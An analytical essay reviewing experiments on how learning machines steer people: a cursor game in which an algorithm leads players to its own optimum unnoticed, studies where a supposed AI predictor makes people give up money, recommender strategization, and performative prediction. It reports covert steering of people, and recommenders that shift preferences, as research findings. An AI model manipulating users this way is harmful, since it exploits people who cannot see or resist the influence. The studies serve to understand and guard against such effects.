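In each pair of trials, the algorithm in experiment 3 used two slightly different slopes, m = Lh and m = (L + Δ)h, where Δ is small. It compared its own cost in the two trials and changed the slope in the direction that had lowered that cost. It repeated this over ten rounds, again starting from m = h, without estimating the person's policy or her costs.

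The reason this works is visible in the person's cost once m = Lh is put into it:

(½ − L/3 + 7L²/30)h² + (2/15 − 22L/75)h + 12/125

The middle term determines whether the person can shrink the bar by moving left or right from the centre. When L is 5/11, 22L/75 equals 2/15, so the middle term disappears and leaves (48/121)h² + 12/125, which is lowest at h = 0. She therefore does best to stay at the centre. When h is 0, m is also 0, so both numbers are at the machine's optimum.

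Suppose a player is at the centre with a cost of 0.096. If the machine's number stayed at 0, she could reduce her cost to 0.087 by moving left to about −0.13. But when she tries this, the machine moves its number to −0.06 and her cost rises to 0.103. Her cost also rises if she moves right, so she correctly goes back to the centre. The machine has not blocked any of her moves, and she can see the true height of the bar at every moment.

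The machine could not have achieved this with a single fixed action. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025), a theoretical paper, defines the *Stackelberg value* as the highest average payoff a player can get from a fixed action when the other player best-responds to it. It uses this value as the standard for judging algorithms that steer a learning opponent. In the cursor game, the machine's best fixed action is m = −0.08. The person then settles at −0.16, and the machine's cost is 0.016. The right policy reduces that cost to 0, because the person's attempts to move away also change m.

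Over the ten rounds, participants moved from near the Stackelberg equilibrium towards the machine's optimum. Neither their final positions nor the machine's final costs differed significantly from that optimum. The machine's slope was still significantly above 5/11, probably because the changes get smaller near the target and ten rounds were too few to reach it.

The statistics reported for the final cursor position in this experiment appear inconsistent. According to the preprint's supplement, all the tests have 19 degrees of freedom, as they would with 20 people. The reported t-value (the distance between the average and the predicted point, in standard errors) is 2.1, and the P-value is 0.07. With 20 people, that t-value would give a P-value of about 0.05, which is borderline significant. The reported figures fit a test on ten values. A small sample makes a real difference harder to detect,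 so the match with the machine's optimum may be less exact than "no significant difference" suggests. The movement away from the starting point was large and is not in doubt.

Chasnov and colleagues also repeated the steering experiment with 20 people playing against a machine that started with m fixed at 0, and with 18 people playing a version that moved the machine's optimum to nine different places in turn. They then repeated all three experiments with costs that followed a differently shaped formula from economics. In each case, play moved to where the theory predicted. The machine can only steer people to points where their own best response is stable, meaning that someone who strays from the point has a reason to come back.

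### Prediction and power in the cursor game

The result of experiment 2 doesn't fit Loewith's hypothesis that better prediction gives a party power. The machine had an accurate, constantly updated estimate of how the person reacts, and the person couldn't see what the machine was doing. Yet the machine's cost rose towards more than twice its starting level. The machine that steered people to its own optimum had no estimate of how they react.

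Someone sympathetic to Loewith could argue that the steering machine did predict something about people, though without any picture of their goals or reasoning. It measured how changing its policy affected its cost through the person's reaction, and its measurements did not differ significantly from the theoretical values. This seems a fair description, but the hypothesis then has to say which predictions count. In experiment 2 the machine could predict how a person responds to an *action* under the present policy. In experiment 3 it measured how the person's response to a new *policy* would affect its own cost, and only this was useful for choosing a policy. A navigation company could similarly have an excellent model of which turn each driver will take today and a poor one of how drivers will behave once the app works differently.

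Steering works because the person learns, by trying, how m will move when she moves. If she predicted less well and treated m as fixed at each moment, the policy m = (5/11)h would leave her at about −0.16, with m at −0.07. Her cost would be 0.106 instead of 0.096, and the machine's would be 0.016 instead of 0. Better prediction therefore helps her a little, but it also lets the machine reach its optimum. The landlord's note works the same way, since it would have no effect on a tenant who had not read it. A party can therefore gain control over the outcome by making itself easier to predict.

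A steered person need not be badly off. In the table, her cost at the machine's optimum is 0.096, worse than the 0.080 she gets when she leads but much better than the 0.144 against a machine that never moves. How much she loses depends on how bad the machine's optimum is for her, and the experimenters chose a fairly mild one.

Her ability to change course is harder to judge. Nothing on the screen showed that the machine's policy was changing from one pair of trials to the next. In a survey after the experiments, participants rated their own success on a scale from −10 (perfect) to 10 (failure), and the median was −6. That median pools 120 people from all the experiments and two sets of cost functions, so it doesn't show how the steered players felt. None of the written comments in the supplement mentions an opponent, though the form only asked for general feedback. If these players didn't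 know that a policy was shaping their choices, they had no reason to look for a way around it.

### What a wiser player could do

Chasnov and colleagues acknowledge that people might reduce the machine's advantage by reasoning at the same level as the machine. A player could choose her policy based on how the machine will learn from it, instead of choosing the best cursor position for the machine's current policy.

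In experiment 3, such a player could have manipulated the machine, which chose its slope by comparing its costs in two trials. If she deliberately moved away from the centre whenever the slope was lower, she would raise the machine's cost in those trials, reverse the comparison and lead the machine to raise its slope. She would accept a bigger bar for a few rounds in exchange for a better policy later. *Deep mechanism design*, a paper on using machine learning to design economic rules, similarly warns that participants may try to sway the resulting policy if they know their behavior will be used in training.

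The machine could then use an algorithm that allows for this, and the person could allow for that in turn, in what game theorists call an infinite regress. Chasnov and colleagues didn't observe one, and suggest that people's and machines' limited computing resources may be the reason. But their participants had very little chance to start one. They couldn't see m, they didn't know the machine's cost function, and the policy they faced changed after every pair of 20-second trials. The experiment shows that the machine steers people in this position, but it doesn't show what they would do if someone explained the game to them first.

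Other features of the experiment limit how far its results apply. The person controlled one number and had one goal, always shown as the height of a bar. Most people using an app have several goals, some of them vague, and no bar showing their progress. Steering might be easier there, because people would notice less, or harder, because a machine that measures reactions to small changes in its policy would get much noisier results. The experimenters also fixed the person's cost function, so the machine could not change what the person wanted, and the results don't apply to systems that shape people's tastes. Isa and colleagues simulated a version in which the person controlled 64 numbers and the machine 128, but they simulated the person too, and they tested only the effect of the machine's speed.

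### Steering for the person's benefit

The same techniques can help someone who can't easily tell a machine what she needs. For example, an exoskeleton, a powered frame that assists the wearer's movements, should make walking less tiring, but effort is hard to measure without equipment that analyses the wearer's breath. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) tested an algorithm for such cases with another cursor game. This time the person and the machine shared a cost function that only the person knew, and the machine could see only the person's actions.

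The algorithm starts with a guess about the best pair of numbers. In one trial it holds m at its guess and records where the person puts the cursor, which becomes its new guess for h. In another trial it lets m move one for one with the cursor. This gives the person some indirect control over m, which she uses to pull it towards the value that suits her. The algorithm takes the value she reaches as its next guess for m. In this game she pulls m halfway to the value that suits her, so once the guess for h is right, the remaining error halves in every round.

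Isa and colleagues tested the simplest version with 80 people, ten from each of eight starting points. They also tested three versions with more dimensions, using 20 people for each. In all four versions, the machine's guess closed in on the person's optimum within ten rounds. As in experiment 3, the machine learned by changing its policy and measuring the result, without working out the person's cost function, but here it moved its guess towards whatever the person preferred.

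This experiment tested cooperation, so it doesn't show what happens when a device also serves someone else's goals, such as a manufacturer's interest in saving battery. The main limitation Isa and colleagues name is that the experimenters again prescribed the cost. They propose testing the algorithm on real exoskeletons against methods that measure the wearer's energy use directly.

Engineers can also have a machine estimate what a person is trying to do and then help her do it. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, a 2026 study, a robot helped people with a wrist-movement task. It treated the shared movement as a game and continually estimated the person's cost function. Twenty participants alternated between two minutes with the robot's help and one minute without. For one representative participant, the robot's estimates settled after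 about 20 seconds. The robot's ability to help came from modelling the person, which fits Loewith's hypothesis better than experiment 2 does. However, the robot's job was to assist, so the person had little reason to resist being modelled.

Brain and muscle interfaces record signals from the user's body, and a program called a decoder turns them into commands for a cursor or an artificial limb. The user learns to produce clearer signals while the decoder learns to read them, so each has to adapt as the other changes. Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, treats the user and the decoder as two learners and tests this approach with people who move a cursor using muscle signals.

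*A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces*, from 2026, proposes a general law for this process, based on how much information the recorded signals carry about what the user intends. Under effective learning, that amount should on average never fall from one step to the next, and the gains should shrink towards zero as it nears the most that the sensors can pick up. This would explain why users improve quickly at first and then level off. The law depends heavily on the condition of "effective learning", which excludes the cases where the user and the decoder confuse each other by changing at the same time. The law also highlights a difference between such a device and the cursor game. A user who wants to pick up a cup loses nothing when the decoder predicts her intention perfectly, because she wants the device to predict it.

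A robot can also influence a person by choosing what to reveal about itself. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* describes teams in which people start with a wrong idea of what the robot can do and correct it as they watch. The robot uses a model of how these expectations change to decide when to take an action that reveals its abilities. Such an action may be a poor move in itself, but it may lead the person to cooperate better for the rest of the task. Here the robot benefits from improving the person's predictions, and the person presumably benefits too.

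When machines can talk, people respond to more than the gains and losses from each move. In a 2026 experiment, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, participants played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and decided in each round whether to cooperate. They exchanged messages with the partner first and knew whether it was a person or an AI agent. They cooperated with agents designed to act fairly about as often as with other people, but less often with agents designed to be selfish or always to cooperate. The always-cooperative agents were probably the easiest to predict, because their behavior hardly varied, but a player who expects her partner to cooperate whatever she does has nothing to lose by not cooperating. Because partners changed every round, participants couldn't learn an agent's policy by testing it, as the cursor players did, so the fair agents probably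 influenced them through their messages.

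## People who believe an AI has predicted their choice

In a preprint from March 2026, Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado tested whether people change their behavior when they merely believe that an AI system has predicted it. They ran four studies with 1,305 participants in all, using a puzzle called Newcomb's problem and stories that resemble it. Unlike the cursor game, in which the machine responded to its players, none of the studies used an algorithm to predict anyone's choice.

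Many participants still gave up a guaranteed dollar because of what they thought the AI had predicted. Naito and Shirado use the term *predictive binding* for restricting one's own choice because one believes that someone or something has already predicted it. If predictive binding is common, a company could influence people who believe it has a predictive advantage, even if it has none.

### Newcomb's problem

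The physicist William Newcomb invented Newcomb's problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). In the problem, a woman faces two boxes set up by a being with an excellent record of predicting what people will do. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. She can take only the opaque box or take both. The being put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that she would take both. It did this before she chose, so her choice cannot change what is in the boxes.

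One argument is that she should take one box, because people who do so nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. *Evidential decision theory* recommends taking one because it judges an act by the results she should expect given that she does it. The other argument is that the million is either there or not, and either way she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. *Causal decision theory* recommends taking both because it counts only what the act itself brings about.

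According to *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Benford, 2010), Nozick found that people divided almost evenly between taking one box and taking both, and that many thought the other half were being silly. Benford, who worked with Newcomb, recalls that Newcomb would take one box because he saw no point in fighting a godlike being. In a more recent survey of philosophers, about 31% favored one box and 40% favored both.

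Some people who defend taking one box make a slightly different argument. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes students who argue that committing to one box makes it likely that the being will put the million there. Hardly anyone disputes this, and it is right if the woman can bind herself before the being predicts her choice, but committing doesn't help her once the being has filled the boxes.

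### A version with an AI and a few dollars

Naito and Shirado put $1 in box A, which every participant could be sure of getting, and either $3 or nothing in box B. They told participants that box B held $3 if a predictor had predicted they would open only box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would open both.

In the first study, with 200 people, the predictor was either a random picker wheel or an "AI", which appeared as a robot whose eyes followed the participant's cursor. The AI was a fixed rule that always predicted the participant would take one box, so everyone who faced it earned $4 by taking both boxes or $3 by taking one. With the AI, 41% took one box, compared with 26% with the wheel.

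A spinning wheel can't predict anyone's choice, so taking one box there only gives up a dollar. A quarter of the participants did so anyway, perhaps because they misunderstood the rules or felt like gambling. Only the difference between the two groups can be attributed to the AI.

The second study had 601 participants and added a conversation. Before they reached the boxes, some of the people who faced the AI had eight exchanges with a chatbot running on GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers had instructed it to make people feel understood and predicted. It asked about the last expensive thing they had bought, brought up luck and regret, described their personality and ended by claiming to know what they would do next. Others went straight from the instructions to the boxes. Half of the people who faced the wheel made ten practice draws first.

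The conversation made no clear difference. After eight rounds of apparent profiling, 42% of participants chose one box, compared with 45% of those who were merely told the predictor was an AI and 15.3% in both wheel groups.

Across the two studies, about 43% of participants took one box with the AI, compared with about 18% with the wheel. The odds of taking one box (the number who did divided by the number who didn't) were 3.39 times as high with the AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.45 to 4.70. This pooled figure averages an odds ratio of about 2 in the first study and a little over 4 in the second. Most of the difference between the studies comes from the wheel groups, since the AI groups behaved much the same in both.

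Naito and Shirado also report that the shift towards one box reduced earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%. The range comes from the payoffs, not from statistical uncertainty. Taking one box always costs $1, which is a quarter of the available money if box B is full and all of it if box B is empty. Since 42.9% of the people who faced the AI took one box, the group lost 10.7% of its possible earnings if box B was full and 42.9% if it was empty. These figures compare the group with one in which everyone takes both boxes. Some people also gave up the dollar when they faced the wheel, so the loss that can be attributed to the AI is smaller, roughly 6% to 25% of possible earnings.

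### When one box pays better

Suppose a participant thinks the AI has probability p of being right, whichever choice she makes, and treats her own choice as evidence of what it predicted. If she takes one box, she expects 3p dollars. If she takes both, she gets the sure dollar plus $3 whenever the AI was wrong, so she expects 1 + 3(1 − p) dollars. One box is better only if p is above two-thirds. In Nozick's version, the threshold is only 50.05%, because the million-dollar prize is a thousand times the sure amount instead of three times.

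On average, participants believed the AI would predict their choice correctly about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, taking one box earns an average of $1.86 and taking both earns $2.14. A participant with average beliefs should therefore take both boxes under evidential reasoning, and causal reasoning recommends both whatever the accuracy.

Some participants' estimates may have been above the threshold even though the average was not. If 40% of participants had put the accuracy at 80% and the rest at 50%, the average would still be 62%, and 40% of them would have had a good evidential reason to take one box. The real answers can't have been split exactly this way, since people who took both boxes also rated the AI above chance. Participants also gave their estimates after choosing, so some of those who took one box may have raised theirs to fit their choice.

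Naito and Shirado's own explanation is based on *internal coherence*, the degree to which a person expects to do what she anticipates doing. A participant may think the AI has detected her inclination. If she also expects to follow it, she expects her choice to match the prediction, so taking one box seems to be a sign that the box is full. If she thinks she might do anything when the time comes, her choice gives her no information about the box. In their statistical model, people reason evidentially to the extent that they are coherent and causally otherwise.

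This is a reasonable account of why people connect their choice with the contents of the box, but it doesn't lower the two-thirds threshold, which already assumes perfect coherence. If coherence were less than perfect, the AI would have to be more accurate for taking one box to be worthwhile. People below the threshold can take one box in the model only because it includes some randomness in their choices, as such models usually do.

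The model also leaves much of the effect unexplained. On a scale where lower is better, it scored 713 for the choices in the second study, compared with 716 for purely evidential reasoning, 729 for purely causal reasoning and 830 for coin tossing. A rule that used only the overall share of one-box choices with the AI and with the wheel would score about 670. Estimated coherence was higher among people who faced the AI (0.68) than among those who faced the wheel (0.44), but Naito and Shirado acknowledge that the evidence for this difference isn't decisive.

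Some participants' comments don't fit either kind of reasoning. One person who had chatted with the AI expected it to predict a preference for the guaranteed dollar, so they took only box B to do the opposite. If the guess was right, box B was empty and the person earned nothing. Participants like this one believed the AI could predict their choice, but they had the rules backwards. A few such cases could account for part of the gap between people's beliefs and their choices.

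### Whether taking one box is a mistake

Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box to anyone who believes the AI is right 80% of the time, because the expected payoff is then $2.40 for one box and $1.60 for both. But someone who accepts this argument can still say that the participants trusted the AI too easily. They had seen no record of its accuracy, and even the simulations that Park and colleagues built from two-hour interviews had failed to predict people's choices in money games.

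Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, rejects the evidential argument for taking one box when the predictor is realistic. Neal describes a Newcomb experiment that could be run today, with imperfect predictions based on statistical patterns in people's history, and argues that participants should take both boxes because their decision can't change what is in them. Neal makes an exception for a predictor that is almost always right. Such a predictor, Neal argues, would have to simulate each person's thoughts, and a person making the choice couldn't tell whether she was the original or the simulation. If she might be the simulation, her choice could cause the million to be there, so even causal decision theory recommends one box. This exception doesn't cover an experiment that represents its predictor with a robot picture and a progress bar.

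Earlier experiments suggest that the wording of the problem strongly affects people's choices. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky described a fictitious computer program that predicted choices from a database, and 65% of their 40 participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky attribute such choices to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something without believing that they can. Their result is similar to Naito and Shirado's and came long before modern AI.

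More recently, *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two studies of a version of Newcomb's problem in which a contestant can take or refuse $1,000, and refusing is equivalent to taking one box. In the first study, 84.8% of 99 people refused the money, compared with 33.7% of 92 in the second. The second study added a sentence saying that the machine used information it had collected before the show. It also had four comprehension questions about the payoffs, while the first had only two, both about cases in which the machine was right. The studies recruited people through different websites, and each excluded about 70% of its recruits, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks.

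*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* puts most weight on the comprehension questions. On this account, people tend to treat a very strong correlation as causal, and thinking about what happens when the machine is wrong reminds them that the money is already either there or not. The same may be true of predictive binding. Naito and Shirado checked that participants understood the rules, but a few more questions about wrong predictions could have changed the numbers substantially, so I wouldn't put much weight on the figure of roughly 40% who took one box with the AI. The difference between the AI and the wheel is better evidence, because the researchers assigned people to one or the other at random and found the difference again ten months later.

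There seems to be no independent replication yet, and no study in which a working AI filled the boxes. The closest is an experiment that recorded people's mouse movements during a Newcomb game and predicted their decisions with 73% accuracy before they made them. With Naito and Shirado's boxes, that accuracy would be enough to give taking one box the higher expected payoff on the evidential calculation. But some of the movements came from the decision itself, and a predictor would have to fill the boxes before then. Neal makes the same objection to a proposal to read decisions from brain signals about a third of a second before people become aware of them, because it leaves no time to think after the prediction. Experimenters using a real predictor would also need to tell participants its track record, so that participants had some reason for their beliefs about its accuracy.

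### Predictions by human experts

In the third study, 303 people read three stories. In one, a phone company has already decided which customers will get a discounted plan, based on a prediction of who will use little data. The customer doesn't know the result yet and can now claim 5GB of free data. Claiming it can't change the decision, but it seems like what a heavy user would do. The other stories were about whether to accept a second job interview and whether to apply for a low-paid task as well as a high-paid one. Each participant read one story with an AI prediction, one with a prediction by human experts and one with no prediction.

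Without a prediction, 10.6% of participants turned down the extra option, compared with 26.7% with an AI prediction and 36.6% with a human prediction. The effect therefore doesn't require an AI, and an experienced manager may be better at producing it. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that people think managers predict better. One participant objected to working for a company that used AI to guess whether candidates were interviewing elsewhere, which is a reason to take the other interview whether or not the prediction was accurate.

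The stories may also overstate predictive binding, because participants could decline an offer out of ordinary caution. One participant turned down the second interview so as not to "jeopardize" an offer from the first company, although the story says the company had already decided. The phone company had fixed eligibility for this year only, so a customer might reasonably decline the free data to look like a light user next year. She would be trying to influence a future prediction, which she can do, rather than yielding to a past one. Participants earned the same payment whatever they answered, so the study also can't show how many would have turned down real data or a real interview.

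### A prediction that came true

In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds of the box game against an AI. For 100 of them, the AI always predicted one box, and for the other 101 it always predicted both.

In the first round, the prediction that people would take both boxes was right for 48.5% of those who received it. By the fifth, it was right for 69.3%. The AI always made the same prediction, so all of the change came from the players. Box B was always empty because of that prediction, so people who took only box B earned nothing, and many of them switched to taking both. This is a small case of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the behavior it predicts. Players' estimates of the AI's accuracy also rose, by about one percentage point a round.

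People would probably have learned the same thing if box B had always been empty for some other reason. The study had no comparison group with a wheel, so it can't separate the effect of being predicted from the effect of finding the box empty. The 30.7% who still took one box in the fifth round may be clearer evidence that people believed in the prediction. About half as many, 15.3%, took one box with the wheel in the second study, although they played only once.

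Repetition also gives people a new reason to take one box. Neal's conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem exclude repeated play, because a player might take one box now so that the predictor will expect her to do the same later. A participant who thought the AI was learning from her could sensibly give up $1 in the first round in the hope of getting $3 in the next. In this study the plan would have failed, since the AI's predictions didn't depend on anything she did.

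When the AI always predicted one box, the share of people who took one box did not change significantly. Those who took only box B found $3 in it every time, so the AI seemed to be right and the choice seemed to pay. Taking both boxes once would have earned them $4 and shown them that the prediction didn't depend on their choice, but they had little reason to try. People in the other group found out sooner that taking one box didn't pay, because it left them with nothing.

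These results count against Loewith's hypothesis if it means that influencing people requires an ability to predict them. The AI followed a fixed rule with no model of anyone, and it changed what people did because of what they believed about it. As with the simple bots that helped people coordinate, any predictive advantage belonged to the researchers, who needed only a rough idea of how people in general respond to being predicted. The phone company in the story could save some free data with the same rough idea, provided its customers couldn't check how good its predictions were.

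## Recommendation systems and the people who try to train them

In the repeated box game, a player who gave up a dollar in the first round to teach the AI something gained nothing, because the AI's predictions were fixed. The same plan can work on a music or video app, because the company trains its recommender on what users do. A user who knows this can choose a song partly for its effect on later recommendations. Researchers use the term *strategization* for behavior that a user adjusts to influence what an algorithm will do later. It gives people some influence over a system that may predict them well.

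### Naive and strategic users

Companies usually treat a person's reaction to a song as information about the song. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, call a user who fits this assumption *naive*. For each recommendation Z, she chooses the behavior B that gives her the highest immediate payoff, U(Z, B). A *strategic* user chooses the policy that gives her the highest expected total payoff over a series of recommendations, given her beliefs, which may be wrong, about how the algorithm turns behavior into recommendations. If the series contains only one recommendation, the two users behave identically.

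Suppose a strategic user would enjoy a cat video but fears that if she shows interest, the app will show her nothing else. If she thinks the app tracks how long she watches, she stops early. If she thinks it counts only likes, she watches to the end without liking the video. Her record therefore depends on her beliefs about how the app works as well as on her taste.

Nobody can observe a user's true tastes directly, so Cen and colleagues varied two things that should not affect how a naive user behaves: what she believes about the algorithm and whether she expects it to recommend anything to her later. They recruited 750 people and analysed 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. Each person listened to two five-minute sessions on a music player that the researchers had built. The player picked songs at random from the charts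 of 16 genres, regardless of what participants did, so differences in behavior could not come from differences in the recommendations.

At the start, half of the participants learned that they would get personal recommendations at the end and give feedback on them. The other half learned that the study was about what music people like in general. In the first session, everyone behaved as they would on an app like Spotify. Before the second session, one group heard that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, another heard that it would give more weight to the time they spent on each song, and a third heard nothing new.

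The group that heard about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, and the group that heard about listening time rated 6.4. Cen and colleagues report 1.9 times as many ratings in their abstract, though these averages give a ratio of about 1.8. People who heard about likes rated 2.9 more songs than the uninformed group, and people who heard about listening time rated 3.0 fewer. The second difference is more interesting because nobody had told these people that likes didn't count. They seem to have assumed at first that music apps count likes, and to have dropped that assumption when they heard about listening time.

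Expecting personal recommendations also led participants to rate 3.6 more songs, skip 3.0 more within the first five seconds, and click 6.9 more times on other controls. They spent less time on each song, which makes sense if they were giving up some enjoyment to show the algorithm more of their taste.

Participants in any experiment may do what they think the researchers want. Cen and colleagues reply that each person saw only one description of the study's purpose and had no hint that the player recorded other clicks. This reply is more convincing for the effect of expecting recommendations than for the effect of how the algorithm was described. If people were adjusting their signals to get better recommendations, the description of the algorithm should have mattered most to those who expected some. Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence of this, which they call surprising. People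 who expected no recommendations also switched to the signal they were told the algorithm used, perhaps to be helpful or out of habit from real apps.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, older participants also strategized. Expecting recommendations led people under 35 to make 5.6 extra fast skips and older people to make 1.3. The older people instead rated more songs and used the other controls more.

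In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described strategizing in daily life, 28% did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. The 47% figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers, and the share it labeled as strategizing had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across ten separate runs. The question also gave two examples of strategizing, which may have encouraged people to remember doing it.

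The individual answers are more informative. One person hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up because they love the band and wanted similar music. Others use private browsing for things they don't want the app to remember, or keep several YouTube accounts. One YouTube user is, in their words, "purposefully unpredictable." They click "like" on videos they dislike, leave unwanted ones playing in an empty room, and find what they want through their subscriptions.

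Such behavior makes a company's data harder to interpret. If likes go up after a change to the algorithm, people may prefer the new suggestions, or they may be working harder to correct them. The experiment doesn't show whether this effort helps users, because the player's songs were random. Cen and colleagues leave that question for later research.

### Teaching an AI to be fair

People also change their behavior for an algorithm that won't recommend anything to them. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool showed this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

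In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), participants accepted or rejected 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other people. In the first experiment, about half of the 213 participants learned that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session. They rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the others did. A second experiment added people who knew that only other participants would meet the AI they were training. They rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI they would meet themselves, and more often than people who weren't training anything.

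*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies with the same basic result. The researchers also invited participants back to play again and told them that their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one the first time still rejected more unfair offers, which Treiman and colleagues interpret as a habit.

Participants in the 2023 experiments sacrificed little money. The researchers paid them 5% of the result of one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer could cost at most 15 cents. Treiman and colleagues say that people might act differently with more at stake. The trainers, unlike the comparison group, also saw a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder that an AI was learning from them. Some trainers may have rejected low offers because they felt watched, and the experiments can't separate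 this from a wish to teach the AI.

The follow-up, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, reversed the AI's role, so that it learned to respond to offers that the participants themselves, or other participants, would make in a later session. A person who wanted to earn as much as possible should therefore accept low offers, both to get the money now and to be able to make low offers later to an AI that had learned to accept them. Across three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers anyway, which suggests that they relied more on intuition than on calculation. Kool had raised this possibility about the earlier studies in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, saying that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences."

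These participants do not fit the model of a strategic user, who acts to improve her own later payoffs. A company that assumed users were self-interested when correcting its data for strategic behavior would therefore misinterpret their behavior.

### Retraining on behavior the system has influenced

A company that retrains its recommender faces a further problem, because its earlier predictions helped produce the training data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a customer to default and so charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. A model that fits the bank's old records well may still be wrong about the loans the bank makes using it.

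Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the lowest average error on a fixed collection of data. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the data that appear when the company uses a model θ. The average error of θ on D(θ) is its *performative risk*. There are then two ways for a model to be best:

- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower error on the data that it produces. A company that retrains on those data gets the same model back.
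- A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, which means judging every model on the data that it would itself produce.

Suppose a video app predicts that a user will pick a sport video next with probability s, and fills that share of its suggestions with sport. She then picks sport with probability p = 0.2 + 0.6s, so she still looks it up a fifth of the time when the app suggests none, and looks up something else a fifth of the time when it suggests only sport.

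The app starts with a forecast of 0.9, perhaps because she joined during a World Cup. She picks sport 74% of the time, and when the company retrains the app on her choices, the forecast falls to 0.74. The app now suggests less sport, so she picks less of it, and the next forecast is 0.644. Each retraining cuts the forecast's distance from 0.5 by 40%. A forecast of 0.5 is stable because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, so retraining doesn't change it.

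The table also shows the expected squared error. This is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a sport video counts as 1 and anything else counts as 0.

| Round | Forecast (s) | Probability that she picks sport (p) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.740 | 0.218 |
| 2 | 0.740 | 0.644 | 0.238 |
| 3 | 0.644 | 0.586 | 0.246 |
| 4 | 0.586 | 0.552 | 0.249 |
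| After many rounds | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Each retraining brings the forecast, s, closer to how often she picks sport, p, but also increases the error. The error is p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s², and substituting p = 0.2 + 0.6s gives 0.20 + 0.20s(1 − s). Retraining ends at s = 0.5, where the error is highest. The optimal forecasts are s = 0 and s = 1, where the error is lowest, at 0.20.

This happens because the user becomes easier to predict. At the stable point, her next choice is as uncertain as a coin toss. If the app suggests only sport, she picks it 80% of the time. A forecast of 100% is then too high, but the error is still smaller than at the stable point because her choices are more regular. A forecast of 0% produces the same error, since she then picks sport 20% of the time. The error therefore gives the company no reason to choose the forecast she would prefer.

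Simple retraining would not find either optimum. At s = 1, the company would see that she picks sport 80% of the time and would lower the forecast. To stay at 1, a system has to account for its own influence, for example by trying different forecasts and comparing the resulting errors. The steering machine in the cursor game improved its policy this way, without a model of the person's goals. A recommender could likewise learn to narrow what people watch without anyone at the company intending it.

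The result depends on how strongly the suggestions influence the user. If p were 0.35 + 0.3s, retraining would still end at s = 0.5, but the error would be 0.35 − 0.40s(1 − s), which is also lowest at s = 0.5, so the app would gain nothing by pushing her to either extreme. For rules of this form, the stable point minimises the error as long as the coefficient of s is below one half.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a single stable point under certain conditions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the requirement as ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the error function, and β limits how quickly the function's slope can change with the model or the data. In the sport example, ε is 0.6 and both γ and β are 2, so γ/β is 1 and the condition holds. If the error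 function lacks the required shape or the data respond too strongly, retraining is not guaranteed to settle.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal points lie near each other under certain conditions, but how near depends on the strength of the influence. In the sport example, the influence is too strong for this result to help. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress that stable models can be far from optimal and develop methods for finding the optimum directly. These methods are useful where lower error also benefits the people involved, but in the video app they would lower error by making the user more predictable.

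Retraining can also lead to false conclusions. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation of predictive policing by Ensign and co-workers, in which a program sent officers each day to the districts with the highest predicted crime. The officers found more crime in the districts they patrolled, their reports went into the next prediction, and the simulated distribution of crime became unrealistic compared with historical records. Ensign and co-workers proposed making the program less likely to send officers back to a district as reports from that district come in.

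### Whether recommenders change what people want

The user in the sport example may have the same tastes throughout. People pick more of what they are shown, and they may stop when it is no longer shown. To show that a recommender has changed someone's preferences, a researcher needs evidence that the person now values different things, or at least that their behavior stays different after the recommendations stop.

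In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues studied how recommenders change preferences, using simulated users whose preferences can be read directly. A recommender with no penalty for changing preferences scored 7.49 when judged by its users' preferences at each moment, but −0.08 when judged by the preferences they started with. Adding a penalty lowered the first score to 5.28 and raised the second to 6.21. The simulated recommender therefore had an incentive to shift preferences, and a penalty could counter it, but these results don't show how much real recommenders shift people's preferences.

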